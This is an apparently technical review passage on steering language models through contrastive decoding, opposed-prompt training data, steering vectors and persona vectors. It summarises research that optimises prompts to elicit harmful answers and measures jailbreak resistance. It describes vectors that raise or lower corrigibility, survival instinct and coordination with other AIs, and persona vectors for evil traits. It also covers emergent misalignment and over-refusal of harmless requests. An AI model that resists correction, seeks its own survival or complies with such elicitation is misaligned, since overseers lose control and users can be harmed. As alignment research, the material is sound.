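The away prompt in these tests was neutral or missing, but it can also describe the opposite of what the developer wants. In *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call their version adversarial contrastive decoding and optimize both prompts instead of writing them by hand. A language model converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it, and a training algorithm can adjust those numbers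 directly without changing the model's weights. The result, called a soft prompt, no longer corresponds to readable words.

One soft prompt starts as an ordinary request to be helpful, respectful and honest, and the algorithm adjusts it until the model refuses harmful requests but still answers harmless ones. The other starts as an order to comply with everything, and the algorithm makes it better at getting harmful answers. The training data consist of 200 requests, half of them harmful, with three responses each. Optimization takes a few minutes per model.

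Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of 100 harmful requests. With a handwritten safe prompt alone, 71.4% of responses were harmless on average. Subtracting a run with a handwritten opposite prompt raised this to 84.4%, and subtracting a run with no system prompt raised it to 85.4%. Describing the unwanted behaviour was therefore no better than using no system prompt in the subtracted run. The optimized pair of prompts reached 92.4%.

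Steering a Llama 2 model away from a description of harm made it safe only when the prompt it was steered toward already made it fairly safe. The model had learned to follow instructions without any safety examples. With the optimized pair of prompts, 96% of its responses to one set of requests were harmless. The rate was still 92% when the harmful prompt was removed and a run with no system prompt was subtracted instead, but it fell to 18% when the safe prompt was removed and the harmful one kept. Without a safe prompt, this model already complies with harmful requests, so adding the harmful prompt hardly changes its behaviour and the subtraction has little to amplify.

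For two chat models with thorough safety training, the harmless rate was already between 98% and 100%, and the method brought it to 100%. On 100 everyday instructions, two of three models did as well as before against an older OpenAI model, while the third's win rate fell from 92% to 85%.

### PromptCD

*PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses readable prompts and applies the idea to several behaviours, including sticking to a supplied text when it contradicts the model's own knowledge. In one example, the text states that the official language of France is English, and the question asks for the official language of a Frenchman's country. Telling Llama 2 to follow the text raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered that of "French" from 19.3 to 17.6, so "French" still had the higher logit. PromptCD subtracts a run in which the prompt tells the model to answer from its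 own knowledge, which makes a shift of this kind large enough to change the answer.

At each step the program adds the chosen token to both runs, so that the two always continue the same text. It scores tokens by

log(toward probability) − strength × log(away probability)

and applies the plausibility rule to the toward run. On one set of questions with contradictory texts, Llama 2 7B gave the text's answer 43.4% of the time by default and 76.0% of the time with PromptCD. But a well-worded prompt alone reached 74.6%. Across four models, the difference between PromptCD and the better of two handwritten prompts ranged from a loss of 1.7 percentage points to a gain of 12.8.

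The safety results look more impressive. Llama 2 7B withstood 40.6% of a set of attacks designed to get past safety training, and PromptCD raised that to 96.7%. Mistral 7B went from 9.9% to 38.7%. Zhang and colleagues used plain harmful requests, which are much easier to withstand and left chat models little room to improve. Bi and colleagues compared PromptCD with the unmodified model and two editing methods, but not with the safe prompt alone, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the subtraction.

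The plausibility rule matters here as much as it did with two models. To check that the model still made sense, Bi and colleagues counted how often its answers contained either the text's answer or the one the model remembered. Llama 2 7B did so in 78.9% of cases by default, 77.8% with PromptCD, and 30.7% when PromptCD was used without the rule. A strength of 0.5 worked better than 0.2 or 0.8 on all three behaviours they tested. Running the model a second time multiplied the time per token by 1.65 to 1.79.

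### When the model refuses or ignores the unwanted prompt

All these methods assume that the model interprets the away prompt correctly and follows it. Suppose a user makes a dangerous request and the reply can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure". Under a prompt asking for a safe response, "Sorry" has a probability of 0.90. The table shows how the probability of "Sorry" changes with different reactions to a prompt asking for a harmful response. The starting probabilities are invented. "Subtraction" means the PromptCD formula; Zhang and colleagues use essentially the same one.

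| Reaction to the harmful prompt | "Sorry" under that prompt | Result with guidance, strength 1.5 | Result with subtraction, strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys it | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Ignores it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Refuses even more firmly | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

If the model follows the harmful prompt, both formulas work. If it ignores the harmful prompt, both prompts produce the same probabilities, and guidance returns the ordinary output of the safe prompt. Subtraction instead takes the square root of every probability, which makes the options more equally likely and the model less safe.

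The last row is worrying. The model is more likely to refuse under the harmful prompt than under the safe one, so the formula treats refusal as a mark of the unwanted behaviour and suppresses it. With subtraction, the model complies more often than not. The plausibility rule doesn't prevent this, because the probability of "Sure" (0.10) is just over a tenth of the probability of "Sorry" (0.90).

This problem seems to have been rare in practice so far. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a handwritten opposite prompt lowered the harmless rate in only 3 of 35 combinations of model and test set, by at most four requests in 100. But five of their seven models had little safety training, so they had little tendency to refuse. Their optimized harmful prompt avoids the problem because the algorithm adjusts it until the model obeys. An operator can check a handwritten away prompt by running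 it alone and reading what the model writes.

### Using opposed prompts to write training data

If the prompts are used only to produce training data, the trained model doesn't need the second run. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) calls this reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation. The usual way to obtain preference pairs without human labellers was to have a model write two responses to the same prompt and then judge which was better. With a small model, the two responses were often equally bad, and the judgment was close to guesswork.

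Yang, Klein and colleagues instead insert a phrase such as "(harmless response)" or "(harmful response)" just before the model's reply. They mark the reply that follows the first phrase as chosen and the one that follows the second as rejected, without reading either. They train a preference model on about 40,000 such pairs for each task, then use it for reinforcement learning on LLaMA-7B.

When a model with 7 billion parameters wrote the data, GPT-4 preferred the result of labelling by prompt to that of the judging method in 84.8% of comparisons for harmlessness and 85.4% for helpfulness. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 60.3% and 47.8%, and human judges also saw a much smaller advantage. In another test, Yang, Klein and colleagues kept the responses from opposed prompts but had the model judge which was better. This was far worse than labelling by prompt at 7 billion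 parameters, but at 30 billion it was slightly worse for harmlessness and slightly better for helpfulness. The case for labelling by prompt therefore weakened as the model became a better judge, and today's models are much better judges than either of these.

The labels were also noisy. On 2,000 pairs that people had labelled for harmlessness, the preference model trained on data from the 7-billion-parameter model matched the human labels 52.4% of the time, barely above chance. The judging method's preference model matched them 35.6% of the time. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that the response to the positive prompt isn't always the better one, because a small model may misunderstand the instructions and sampling is random. It proposes also using the two prompts to score the responses after the model has written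 them, then training with DPO.

Mu and colleagues used a related approach in 2025. Their DPO data included 10,000 pairs in which the rejected response answered the same question under a different system prompt, and 10,000 in which it answered a request with looser constraints. These pairs contrast following the current instructions with following different ones, so the method doesn't require asking a model to behave badly.

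### Differences that nobody described

Even if the model follows both prompts, its responses may differ in more than the described respect. Yang, Klein and colleagues therefore recommend making the two prompts look as similar as possible, which they think is often more worthwhile than making them more strongly opposed. For example, some of their early prompts mentioned politeness, and the trained model soon learned to raise its score by beginning most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many of these mentions. When they later used prompts that asked only for harmlessness, the model often gave harmless answers that were irrelevant to the conversation.

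Longer answers are another likely side effect. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the model trained for helpfulness wrote over a hundred words and wrongly credited him with the video camera. A model trained only to imitate the responses to the "helpful" prompt replied "The light bulb." One example proves little, but unhelpful answers tend to be short, so a preference model trained to reject them may learn to reward length.

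An unintended difference between the two prompts can do more damage when guidance is applied at every token. Suppose that the toward prompt asks for a kind reply and the away prompt for a curt, cruel one. After each sentence, the model stops with a probability of 0.1 under the first and 0.5 under the second, so its replies average 10 sentences and 2 sentences. Guidance at a strength of 1.5 lowers the probability of stopping to 0.036, for an average of 28 sentences. At a strength of 3, the probability is 0.0014 and the average is about 730 sentences. In a real model, the probability of stopping would rise as the reply ran on, so the effect would be less extreme, but guidance would still lengthen replies when the toward prompt asks only for kindness. Asking for "a short, kind reply" and "a short, cruel reply" fixes this, but the same approach works only for differences that someone has noticed.

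### Telling a model not to mention something

The simplest alternative to contrast is to write "do not mention X" in the prompt. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*. They wrote conversations that lead naturally from one topic to a rival, such as Nike to Adidas, and told the model to stay with the first and avoid the second. In some conversations, the user asks outright about the forbidden topic. GPT-4 judged whether the reply mentioned the forbidden topic, directly or indirectly, and agreed with human annotators at least 94.5% of the time.

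| Model | Mentions the topic without the instruction | Mentions it with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B, after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B, after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The instruction had no useful effect on the untrained OpenHermes models, and may have made the smaller one slightly worse. These models sometimes answered the question and then apologized for answering. GPT-4 did much better, so this isn't a fixed limitation of language models. All the models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

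Castricato and colleagues also applied guidance at a strength of 1.5 to make the models more sensitive to the instruction, but it had minimal effect. This would be expected for the untrained models, because guidance amplifies the difference that an instruction makes, and this instruction made almost none. An away prompt that told the model to talk about Adidas would avoid the word "not", as a negative prompt does in an image generator. Their test strengthened the negated instruction instead, so it doesn't show how well such an away prompt would work.

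Training with a method called direct principle feedback did work. A larger model wrote a conversation in which the chatbot's last reply mentions the forbidden topic, then criticized that reply and rewrote it to remove the mention. The original became the rejected response and the revision the chosen one. A filter removed pairs in which the revision still mentioned the topic. Because the revision starts from the original, the two have more in common than two responses written separately from opposed prompts. Such similar pairs isolate the concept well, but likelihood displacement is also most likely when responses are similar.

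The data set contained 162,000 conversations. Castricato and colleagues trained with DPO at β = 0.5, which corresponds to a strength of only 2 in the ratio formula, because they wanted the models to stay the same in other respects. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, and without the instruction the models mentioned the topics as often as before. The test topics didn't appear in training, so the models had learned to avoid whatever topic the prompt named. Castricato and colleagues leave open whether this extends to whole categories or to several forbidden topics at once.

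Several prohibitions at once may well be harder to follow than one. When Mu and colleagues added a list of banned words to some of their system prompts, both Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and their trained version of it failed noticeably more often. This may be because the list gave the models more to keep track of, rather than because of negation. In another of their tests, the rules told the model to output a specific text under specific conditions, and the pass rates of five leading models of early 2025 fell toward zero as the number of rules rose to 20.

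## Steering vectors made from paired prompts

Guidance with two opposed prompts runs the model twice for every token. A steering vector avoids the second run, because a program computes the contrast between the prompts once and reuses it. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* that a steering vector slowed the model by about 7% on 100 science questions. The model also doesn't have to follow an instruction to misbehave, because it can process an example of the bad behaviour instead.

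### One pair of prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced the simplest version, activation addition:

1. The user writes a pair of short texts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and the program pads the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. The program runs the model on each text and records the activations that enter one chosen layer, at every token position.
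3. It subtracts the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, position by position.
4. It multiplies the result by a strength, typically below 15.
5. When the model processes a new prompt, the program adds the result to the activations entering the same layer, usually at the start of the prompt.

In the terms of the general recipe, the new prompt's own activation is the anchor.

With this vector, a model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of the insult it gave without steering. In another test, Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL using "weddings" as the toward text and a blank space as the away text. The vector worked even at the first layer, worked best at the sixth, and was less effective at later layers. At the sixth layer, over 90% of continuations contained a word related to weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Steering also improved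 the model's predictions of real sentences about weddings and left its predictions of unrelated sentences about as good as before.

The effect on toxicity was smaller. On 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic text, steering lowered the average toxicity score of the 6.7-billion-parameter model OPT from 0.134 to 0.112, but worsened its disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8. A method that contrasts two prompts at every token reached a toxicity score of 0.122, but with a disfluency score of 56.6. On the newer Llama 3, steering reduced toxicity only from 0.114 to 0.108.

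Turner and colleagues also argue that steering might bring out behaviour that no prompt can. For example, a model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may be able to produce both eloquence and mathematics, but it has learned that the two don't occur together, so every prompt that calls for mathematics also makes eloquence unlikely. Adding a vector for eloquence might let the model write eloquently about mathematics. They offer this as a hypothesis, and the wedding and toxicity experiments don't test it.

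### Averaging many pairs

A single pair of texts differs in many ways. "Love" and "Hate" have different spellings, and each appears in its own set of stock phrases. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. One of their questions tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents. Answer A is yes and answer B is no. To build a vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept such changes, they wrote the question out twice, once followed by A and once by B. The two texts differ in a single token, and the program reads the activations at that token:

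vector = average over all pairs of (activation at the wanted letter − activation at the unwanted letter)

The program later adds this vector, multiplied by the strength, at one layer and at every position after the user's prompt.

The choice of layer matters because the lower layers mostly represent which letter the text contains. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, examples of refusing and complying were mixed together at layer 9 and formed separate groups at layer 10. Steering worked best around layer 13 in that model and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one.

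The table gives the original results for the larger model. Each number is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, over 50 questions that the researchers had not used to build the vector.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
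| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Adding the vector raised six of the seven behaviours, and subtracting it lowered all seven. For five of them, subtracting had at most half the effect of adding. Subtracting had the larger effect on refusal, perhaps because refusal started at 0.78 and had little room to rise. Both adding and subtracting the vector slightly lowered sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

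Steering also worked when combined with a system prompt. Telling the model not to be corrigible lowered its corrigibility score only from 0.57 to 0.53. Subtracting the vector alone lowered it to 0.45, and doing both lowered it to 0.32.

Panickssery and colleagues then removed the answer options, let the models write freely, and had GPT-4 rate the answers. All seven behaviours moved in the intended direction. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the smaller model called it a great idea if they added the sycophancy vector at a strength of 2, and advised against it if they subtracted the vector at the same strength. Fine-tuning the model on the same sycophancy questions did not have this effect on free text. Steering hardly changed scores on a test of general knowledge, but higher strengths made the writing worse, so they used only a narrow range of strengths.

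### Subtracting a vector and removing a component

A simple example shows what subtracting a steering vector does to an activation that contains little of the unwanted concept. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and activations average (3, 1) on examples with the concept and (1, −1) on examples without it. The steering vector is the difference, (2, 2).

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives a convenient way to measure how much of the concept an activation holds. Draw a line through the two averages and mark the negative one as −1 and the positive one as +1. The position of any activation along that line is

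2 × (activation − midpoint) · vector ÷ (vector · vector)

The midpoint here is (2, 0), and the vector's dot product with itself is 8. A new prompt with the activation (0.5, 0) is therefore at 2 × (−3) ÷ 8 = −0.75, close to the negative examples.

Subtracting the vector gives (−1.5, −2), which is at −2.75, far beyond the negative examples. Subtraction at a strength of 1 always moves an activation down by 2, even when there is nothing to remove. The layers above may then receive numbers unlike any they processed in training.

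The alternative is to remove only the part of the activation that lies along the vector. The dot product of (0.5, 0) and (2, 2) is 1, and the vector's squared length is 8, so that part is one eighth of the vector, or (0.25, 0.25). Removing it leaves (0.25, −0.25).

| Starting activation | Position | After subtracting the vector | Position | After removing the component | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
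| (3, 1), a typical positive example | 1 | (1, −1) | −1 | (1, −1) | −1 |
| (0.5, 0), little of the concept | −0.75 | (−1.5, −2) | −2.75 | (0.25, −0.25) | −1 |

Both operations turn the typical positive example into the typical negative one. Removal makes only a small change to the second activation because there is little to remove. Dynamic negative guidance has the same advantage over ordinary negation in image generators.

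Removing the component takes an activation only to the level of the negative examples here because their average, (1, −1), happens to have no component along the vector. If every activation were 5 higher in both numbers, the steering vector would still be (2, 2), and the second activation would be (5.5, 5), still at −0.75. Subtracting the vector would take it to −2.75 as before. Removing its component would again leave (0.25, −0.25), which is now at −6. Removal always sets the component to zero, but activations without the concept may have a nonzero component. A safer rule would lower an activation to the level of the negative examples and leave it unchanged if it is already that low.

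### What else the difference picks up

Averaging over many pairs removes random differences but keeps systematic ones. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists length, grammar, shared words, answer format and the framing of the task as common examples. If the wanted texts are always longer than the unwanted ones, the vector will partly encode length.

If the wanted answer is always A, each pair's difference includes the difference between A and B as well as the concept, and averaging doesn't remove it. Making A the wanted answer in half the questions and B in the other half cancels the letter difference and leaves the concept.

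Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, measured how much this matters. They used NormBank, a data set in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. They built their vectors from activations just before the model's answer, always using A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept each vector fixed and changed what the letters stood for. A vector toward "expected" should now push the model toward whichever letter stands for "expected" if it carries the meaning, but still toward C if it carries the letter.

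The table shows averages over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each number is the change in the log-probability of the answer steered toward, relative to the answer steered away from, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. A change of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Change if we follow the original letters | Change if we follow the meanings |
|---|---|---|
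| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

A test with the original letters would have shown excellent control. After the change, the vectors mostly kept pushing toward the old letters, and in two cases they pushed away from the intended meaning. Reordering the options showed that the vectors followed the letter more than its row. The effect was weaker when X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3 replaced A, B, C.

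A part of each vector containing 15.4% of its squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing this part did not make the vectors follow meaning any better, so they didn't contain a strong but hidden direction for the concept. Reading the activations before the answer options appeared nearly eliminated the letter effect.

Not every vector behaves this way. In a larger test that also varied the symbols and the order of the options, one of the four models, Qwen, followed meaning more than letters. On another data set, with the labels bad, ok and good, the vectors followed meaning under all five new assignments. Nobody can tell in advance which kind of vector they have, so a test with reassigned letters is worth the small effort.

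Gao and colleagues also retested three of the vectors published by Panickssery and colleagues on both sizes of Llama 2 Chat. The refusal vector made the models much more likely to choose the refusing answer in multiple-choice questions but didn't increase refusal in free text. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy in multiple-choice questions but increased it in free text. Multiple-choice scores therefore don't reliably predict what a steered chatbot will write.

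Wang and colleagues build their pairs from clues for a word-guessing game instead of answer letters. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", they pair a request for a word that fits "money, finance, teller, account" (the wanted prompt) with a request for a word that fits "money, finance, bonds, reserve" (the unwanted prompt). The shared clues keep both prompts on the same subject. A language model writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words. The program discards lists that contain the answer or a near-synonym, that differ in length by more than two tokens, or that nearly duplicate another list. It also discards pairs that a language model rejects in a second check, and pairs whose activations a simple classifier can't tell apart. About a quarter of the pairs remain after this filtering.

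The same recipe can produce vectors for behaviours, with "refusal" or "honest" as the word to guess. A judge model scored Llama 3.1 8B's answers from 0 to 2 for how clearly they showed the wanted behaviour. The table compares the clue-based vectors with contrastive activation addition. High scores in the last two columns are bad because they mean the model refused harmless requests or disagreed with reasonable opinions.

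| Method | Refusing harmful requests | Correcting users' false claims | Refusing harmless requests | Disagreeing with reasonable opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.36 | 1.24 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Clue-based vectors | 1.66 | 1.54 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The clue-based vectors were stronger and more selective. The two methods differ in the format of the pairs, the filtering, and the number of contrasts averaged, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues call the results on behaviour preliminary.

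Their experiments on words also show that a vector depends heavily on its away term. They built five vectors toward "bank", each away from a different word, such as "treasury" or "lender". The cosine similarity between these vectors was only about 0.3 to 0.4. The vector built with "treasury" reliably turned "treasury" into "bank", but failed when the model had been about to write "lender". The average of the five vectors worked better, and also worked to some extent on related words that none of the five had used.

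Another way to avoid confounded pairs is to take the direction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to recognizable ideas. Fang and colleagues used single features to make reasoning models adopt a particular strategy, such as backtracking or checking an answer by a second method. On competition maths problems, this increased the intended strategy in 76% of cases, as rated by judge models, compared with 62% for vectors made from contrasting examples. Fang and colleagues attribute the gap to examples that mix several strategies. Part of it may come from selection, since they tried dozens of candidate features on a validation set and kept the best.

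### Unreliable and reversed steering

A vector that works on average can still fail on many individual prompts. Braun tested contrastive activation addition on 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2 7B Chat. For each set, he measured the share of questions where steering toward a behaviour made the model less likely to choose the matching answer. Steering can also fail for entire behaviours. A 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, cited in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), found that many behaviours didn't respond at any layer or strength, and that for some the vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

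Reversal can happen when the differences between paired prompts point in different directions. Suppose three pairs have the differences (6, 1), (3, 3) and (−3, 2). Their average is (2, 2), the same vector as in the earlier example. But the dot product of (2, 2) with the third difference is −2, so on prompts like those in the third pair, adding the vector moves the activation slightly away from the concept.

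Braun found that steering vectors were more reliable when the differences from individual prompt pairs pointed more closely in the same direction as their average. Vectors were also more reliable when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering direction, meaning that the gap between their averages was large compared with the spread within each group. Researchers can calculate both quantities before steering a model.

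Braun also built vectors from seven styles of prompt. For the same behaviour, the seven vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one style tended to be hard to steer with the others. This suggests that rewording the pairs is often not enough to fix poor steering. Braun concludes that steering fails when no single straight direction approximates the model's representation of a behaviour well. His tests used multiple-choice answers, so some of the variation could also come from the answer letters or the format.

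Bas and Novak, by contrast, found no correlation between a vector's success and the gap between its two groups of examples (r = −0.045). They built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts written to bring out each trait or its opposite. However, they used the raw gap, while Braun divided it by the spread, and a large gap may not mean much if both groups are widely scattered. It is also unclear what they measured, because the paper describes the gap as a difference in activations in one place and in trait scores in another.

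They did find that the type of behaviour matters. The table gives average scores out of 100 for how well the model showed the behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

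Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but can't supply the facts needed to sound like Marie Curie. Steering also made answers less relevant, which these scores don't measure. Across all their trials, relevance averaged 44 out of 100 for steering, compared with about 80 for prompting. Some trials used steering strengths that were too high, so a well-tuned vector would do better, although it might still change other behaviours unintentionally.

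### Whether subtraction works

The Llama 2 results suggest that moving away from a behaviour is harder than moving toward it. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated a possible reason in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, using a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to break down the difference between wanted and unwanted examples. For praise, most of the strongest features of the wanted examples were closely related, covering encouragement, admiration and good wishes, while those of the unwanted examples were scattered over crime, sarcasm, fatigue, disappointment and professional conduct.

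Soo and colleagues then built vectors from different numbers of wanted and unwanted features. Vectors that pushed away from many unwanted features and toward only a few wanted ones performed poorly, so their final method ignores unwanted features. They suggest that there are many more ways to lack a quality than to have it, and that pushing away from all of them suppresses language the model needs to write coherently. If they are right, steering away from concepts may be inherently less effective than steering toward them.

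The evidence for this is limited. The test of combinations covered two concepts, anger and praise, in one small model, with ten samples per combination. The scatter also depends on the choice of unwanted examples, and Soo and colleagues report that the unwanted features were very sensitive to it. For a conspiracy vector, the unwanted examples included remarks about the weather and a phone battery, which have little in common except not being about conspiracies. The goal was also always to produce the wanted concept. When an operator wants to remove one specific behaviour instead, the away term is compact and the toward term is scattered.

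Fang and colleagues ran a small test of that case. They took the feature for checking an answer by a second method and subtracted it at every token while a reasoning model worked on problems from a 2024 maths competition. The number of such checks fell only from 13 to 9 per response, and the average response shortened from about 14,000 tokens to 12,000. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30, which could easily be chance. Fang and colleagues think constant subtraction is too blunt because it also removes checks that would have caught a mistake. The test used a single feature, and a vector made from paired prompts might have done worse.

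### How strongly to steer

A strength of 1 means different things in different papers. Panickssery and colleagues add the difference between the averages without rescaling it, while Soo and colleagues first shrink every vector to length 1 and then use strengths of around 100. The strengths can't be compared across the two papers, but the general pattern is similar.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, even weak steering makes predictions of ordinary text worse, and that at low strengths the damage grows with the square of the strength. They assume the unsteered model fits its training text perfectly, so any steering makes the fit worse, but weak steering does so only slightly. As the strength increases, the probability of the wanted concept follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. A middle range of strengths should therefore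 be useful, because the concept has become likely and the damage is still small. Real language models showed the same valley-shaped curve of damage around zero strength on a million tokens of web text, and the S-shaped curve also appeared in most cases.

At extreme strengths, the prompt barely affects the model's output. A language model rescales activations to a standard size before using them, so their direction matters more than their size. In the two-dimensional example, adding 100 times the vector turns (0.5, 0) into (200.5, 200) and (3, 1) into (203, 201). After rescaling, these are almost the same, although the prompts were quite different. Increasing the strength further changes almost nothing, so the damage eventually levels off.

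Bas and Novak got less favourable results. As they raised the strength from 1 to 20, scores for the intended trait usually rose a little, peaked early and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. The results probably differ because Taimeskhanov and colleagues asked their judges only whether the concept was present, while Bas and Novak asked how well the answer expressed the trait. A string of words like "happiness" and "laughter" might pass the first test. In Bas and Novak's experiments, vectors built from more examples still worked at higher strengths, although the paper shows this in detail only for a vegan character.

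The steering strength that best produces the target behaviour in short samples may make the model much worse at answering questions. Soo and colleagues tested four steering methods on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. All four left general ability nearly unchanged up to a strength of about 40 or 50, but scores on knowledge and reasoning tests fell sharply between 50 and 150. The best strength for their love vector in the same model, judged on short continuations of "I think", was 80.

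Fang and colleagues choose the steering strength by starting at 15 and lowering it one step at a time until the model stops repeating itself. This finds the highest strength that doesn't visibly break the text, but the model may already be much worse in less visible ways. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend using such a strength only as an upper bound, and searching below it for the one that most increases the concept's presence without worsening predictions by more than a fixed amount. That strength is still a compromise, because in their theory the strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the prompt.

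## Persona vectors built from a written trait

For the steering vectors described so far, someone had to write the contrast pairs or design a scheme for producing them. In *Persona vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and other researchers in a programme run by the AI company Anthropic automated this work. Their method needs only a character trait's name and description. A language model uses the description to write opposing system prompts, and the target model's answers to those prompts supply the contrast. They call the result a persona vector. The paper concentrates on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts).

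### From a description to a vector

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reused the pipeline for ten personality traits and described its steps. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a newsletter summary of the method, adds a few details.

1. The developer supplies a name, such as "evil", and a description of the trait.
2. A strong language model (originally Claude 3.7 Sonnet) writes five pairs of system prompts, in which one prompt calls for the trait and the other discourages it. It also writes 40 questions that give the trait a chance to appear, such as how people should treat animals, and a rubric for scoring answers from 0 to 100.
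3. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, ten times each. The other half is for testing.
4. A judge model scores the answers, and the program discards those that don't match their prompt.
5. The program averages the target model's activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer. At each layer, the mean for answers with the trait minus the mean for answers without it is the persona vector.
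6. The developer keeps the vector from the layer where steering works best.

Step 4 removes cases where the model ignored or refused the unwanted prompt. For example, *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) kept a pair of answers only if the answer written under the evil prompt scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. Step 5 uses free text, which avoids the problem with answer letters, but the vector can still pick up other differences, such as a theatrical tone.

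Feng and colleagues then steered a model with their vectors and had a judge score the answers to the test questions. The table shows five of the ten traits.

| Trait | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
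| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Subtracting a trait's vector works well here when the model already shows the trait strongly, as with calmness. Adding the vector for such a trait does nothing, because the scores are already near the top. Self-interest scores had plenty of room to rise but hardly did when that trait's vector was added, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training.

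Safety training can also stop the pipeline earlier. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran it on 53 traits in two models. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits started low and rose with steering, 24 were already strong and rose little, and one fitted neither description. In gpt-oss-20b, the counts were 18, 29 and 5. The remaining trait was "evil", and gpt-oss-20b refused to write the answers whenever that word appeared in the system prompt, so the contrast had no answers on the toward side. The judge was gpt-oss-20b itself, although on three traits its scores followed much the same pattern as another judge's.

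Zeng and colleagues got around this by extracting the vector from a fine-tuned variant of the same model. The vector also brought out the trait in the original model, though some refusals remained in its written reasoning. The original model therefore had a usable direction for evil that the standard method had failed to find. This failure makes it harder for developers to monitor a well-trained model for its worst traits, because those are the traits it is most likely to refuse to act out.

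### Subtracting after training or adding during it

A model can pick up unwanted traits from training data that don't obviously contain them. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on wrong answers to maths problems, and it became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination in other conversations. This is a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault changes a model's behaviour in many other areas.

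Persona vectors can help predict whether training on a data set will strengthen a trait. The program compares the data set's answers with the answers the model would have written itself, and measures how far the difference points along the trait's vector. The larger this measurement, the more of the trait the model tends to acquire in training. In a large collection of real conversations, this method found examples that a judge model had missed, including answers to vague questions, which turned out to promote hallucination.

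A developer who wants to use the data anyway can train the model normally, then subtract the vector from its activations whenever it writes an answer. Another method, called preventative steering, is to add the vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning and stop when training ends. Anthropic found that both methods reduced the trait. Subtraction also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while preventative steering left them almost unchanged.

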